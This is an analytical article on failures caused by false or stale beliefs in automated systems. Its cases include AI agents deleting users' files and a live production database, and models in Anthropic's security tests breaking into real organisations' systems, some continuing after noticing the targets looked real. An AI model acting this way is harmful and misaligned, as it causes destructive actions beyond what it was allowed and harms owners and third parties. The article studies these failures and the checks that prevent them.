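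The new records did not prevent every false belief from spreading. While staff were voting on a name for the manager, an employee claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague named Mihir. The agent accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and the agent announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in. A list of purchase costs doesn't prevent this kind of error, but requiring the agent to count the votes itself might have stopped it at the first step.

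## Documented failures and what they cost

A false belief in an office shop might cost a few discounts. Elsewhere, automated systems that acted on false beliefs have destroyed data, broken into companies and contributed to injuries and deaths. Three of the cases below involve language-model agents and two involve other automated systems:

| Case | What the system or its operators took to be true | What was true | Kind of error |
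|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A new folder existed and had received the files | The folder was probably missing, and the files were gone | Never true |
| Anthropic's security tests, from April 2026 | Every computer within reach was part of a simulation | Some belonged to real organisations | Never true |
| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | A person had struck the car's side | The car had hit her head-on, and she was underneath it | Never true |
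| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A file listed only temporary duplicates | The file now listed the live system | Stale |
| Patriot battery, February 1991 | The clock was accurate, and batteries ran for only a few hours | The clock was a third of a second off after 100 hours | Clock: never true. Running time: stale |

### Files sent to a folder that may not have existed

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets a language model run commands on the user's computer. He asked the agent to move the files in its working folder to a new folder. The agent gave the command to create the folder, assumed it had worked, and began moving files. After several failed searches for the files, it told him they were gone.

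Users in a Hacker News discussion quoted the agent's message, which said that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the agent had misread the later moves as successful. A read-after-write check, run before the agent moved any files, would have shown whether the folder existed. But the agent also wrote that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it. If that is right, the agent could move files to a place it couldn't inspect, and it should not have moved them there.

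How the files disappeared is unclear. According to Gupta's account, which Slashdot summarises, each file took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the previous one, so only the last survived. Gupta said he knew almost nothing about the Windows command involved and had used AI to help write this analysis. In the discussion, one commenter said that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name, and another that the command would have created the folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, and the agent's output showed none. These commenters are anonymous and contradict one another.

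Gupta had given the agent a separate test folder, which limited the loss. He said he was ready to pay for Anthropic's Claude instead, but several people replied that Claude had deleted their files too. They recommended keeping backups and running such agents where they can't reach anything important. Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment.

### Real organisations taken for a simulation

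Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false from the start because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

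All three models saw evidence that their targets were real, but they responded differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued anyway. In two of these, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. An unreleased research model eventually noticed that a computer it had broken into had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

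Anthropic points out that security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence against a simulation. Karpathy had the same problem when he showed Gemini 3 news articles, because the model's false belief already explained almost anything it could see. But a model doesn't need to be sure a target is real before it stops. If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning an exercise for no reason, the model should stop once it gives the target a 0.1% chance of being real. Anthropic says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what the company wants, whatever the model believed, and plans more training on this.

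The most direct check would have been for the testers to try opening a public website from the test machine before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that validating the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the runs live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

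In the worst incident, the model obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published software that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its partners, and was discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

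Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction also affects the remedy. A July article in Fortune (2026) described the models as breaking out of an isolated environment, which would call for stronger barriers. In Anthropic's account, the models used an open connection, so the testers first needed to check that a barrier existed.

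### A frontal collision taken for a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise, a General Motors company, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the collision.

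The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. After she fell, only her legs were in view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car failed to locate her and could have stopped where it was.

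The car needed to account for the missing person before it moved. It had been tracking someone directly in front of it, and that person still had to be somewhere after the collision. A rule that treats a pedestrian who vanishes at close range as possibly under the car would have favoured staying stopped, even if the car still got the direction of the impact wrong. Stopping unnecessarily would have blocked a lane for a while, which is much less serious than moving with someone underneath.

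The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane because of a mapping error, so it tried to reach that lane. Cruise describes this error as a contributing factor and not a leading cause. The company updated the software and filed a recall in November.

The woman suffered serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise paused its operations across the country. The company sacked many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024). Not all of these consequences came from the car's mistake. The department accused Cruise of failing to disclose, at a meeting the day after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had played or tried to play the full video at the briefings but hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud, and that poor internet connections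 had probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, blamed the suspension on the conduct of Cruise's leaders and employees.

### A file that no longer listed the duplicates

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. He manages its servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. In February 2026, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to the same setup. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes how the agent ended up deleting the platform.

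Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as if it weren't there and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one.

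| Point in the evening | What the state file listed | What Terraform's "destroy" command would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first build | Nothing, because the file was missing | Nothing |
| After Grigorev stopped the build | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the old folder | The live platform | The live platform |

The agent then said it would use "destroy", because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be cleaner. This plan would have been sound before the agent replaced the file. By replacing it, the agent had made its own belief about the file's contents stale. The old file's description of the platform was still largely accurate. This reading assumes that the agent had the duplicates in mind, but it may not have considered what the file listed at all.

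Grigorev saw the message, thought it logical and let the agent continue. He had reviewed the agent's reason for the command but not the list of what it would delete, which would have shown the live database. The command removed the database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups. The platform had collected data for two and a half years, and one table held 1,943,200 rows of course answers. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see from his account, and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for his cloud services because he upgraded his support plan to get a faster response. The agent had advised him against sharing the infrastructure, which would have saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

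Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared online storage, turned on deletion protection and made backups that Terraform doesn't control. Each night, an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. This tests whether he has backups he can restore, as he had wrongly believed that evening. Agents may no longer run Terraform commands, but they can propose a plan, which he reviews and carries out himself.

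### A clock error that grew for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

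When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only in that area. If an object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with only 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion introduced a tiny error that grew with the count:

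| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the search area. The computer then ignored the signal that could have exposed its error. Each new time value was already wrong when the computer calculated it, so the time was not strictly a stale belief.

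The Army's belief about how people used the Patriot had become stale. Engineers had designed the system for Europe, where it would operate for a few hours in one place and then move. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems for that long.

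The Army released corrected Patriot software on 16 February. Five days later, it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, although it had enough data to work out the limit. The radar's range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50%, the point at which tracking failed, after 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a restart every eight hours would have kept the clock error below 0.03 seconds. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day.

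### How much an incident report can prove

A single well-documented case can show that a failure happens and how much harm it can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens. People rarely report a false belief that did no harm, such as when an agent expects a folder to exist but notices in time that it is missing. False beliefs are therefore more common, and typically less harmful, than they appear from published cases.

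Anthropic's is the only one of the five cases with a count of uneventful runs. Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say in how many runs the prompt was wrong about the internet, so one can't calculate how often a misinformed model went on to attack a real system. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that this disclosure and a similar one by OpenAI nine days earlier do not establish a pattern across the industry. The newest model was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, but the three incidents don't show that newer models behave better, because each model faced a different situation. Anthropic says it would need more tests to establish that.

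Public databases don't show how often these failures happen, because counting their entries would measure press coverage more than failures. The AI Incident Database bases its Gemini CLI entry on one press report and marks the central claims as alleged. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in another database, combines Gupta's loss with a separate security flaw. It adds that Google issued urgent patches, which could suggest that Google had found and fixed the cause of the file loss.

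These failures are also hard to attribute to a single missing check. Grigorev blames himself for the DataTalks.Club loss, saying he relied too much on the agent and on untested backups, and Tom's Hardware likewise blames poor supervision. A March article in Fortune (2026) calls a setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on a later interview, describes a series of individually reasonable decisions, including letting the agent act without asking permission. These explanations are compatible, since changing any one of several decisions might have saved the database. At Dhahran, an accurate clock would have let the battery track the missile, but an interceptor could still have missed it.

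Official and commissioned inquiries are more thorough than press reports, but they have gaps. GAO examined the Patriot's program and did its own check of the corrected calculation, but it had no recording from the battery because US commanders had feared that data recorders might shut the system down. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview the regulators who had accused its client of withholding information, and it did not review the cars' safety. Cruise removed parts of Exponent's report on the technical causes before publishing it. The news stories about the collision draw on the same findings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

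An agent's own explanation is even weaker evidence. Gemini CLI confessed to "gross incompetence". In the same month, an agent from Replit deleted a live database and apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). A language model writes such a message afterwards from the text in its context window, so its account of the cause is a guess that someone still has to check against the commands and their results. Investigators can do this only if the operator has kept a full record. Anthropic found its incidents by rereading transcripts from months of tests. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the time of its disclosure had not noticed the intrusions.
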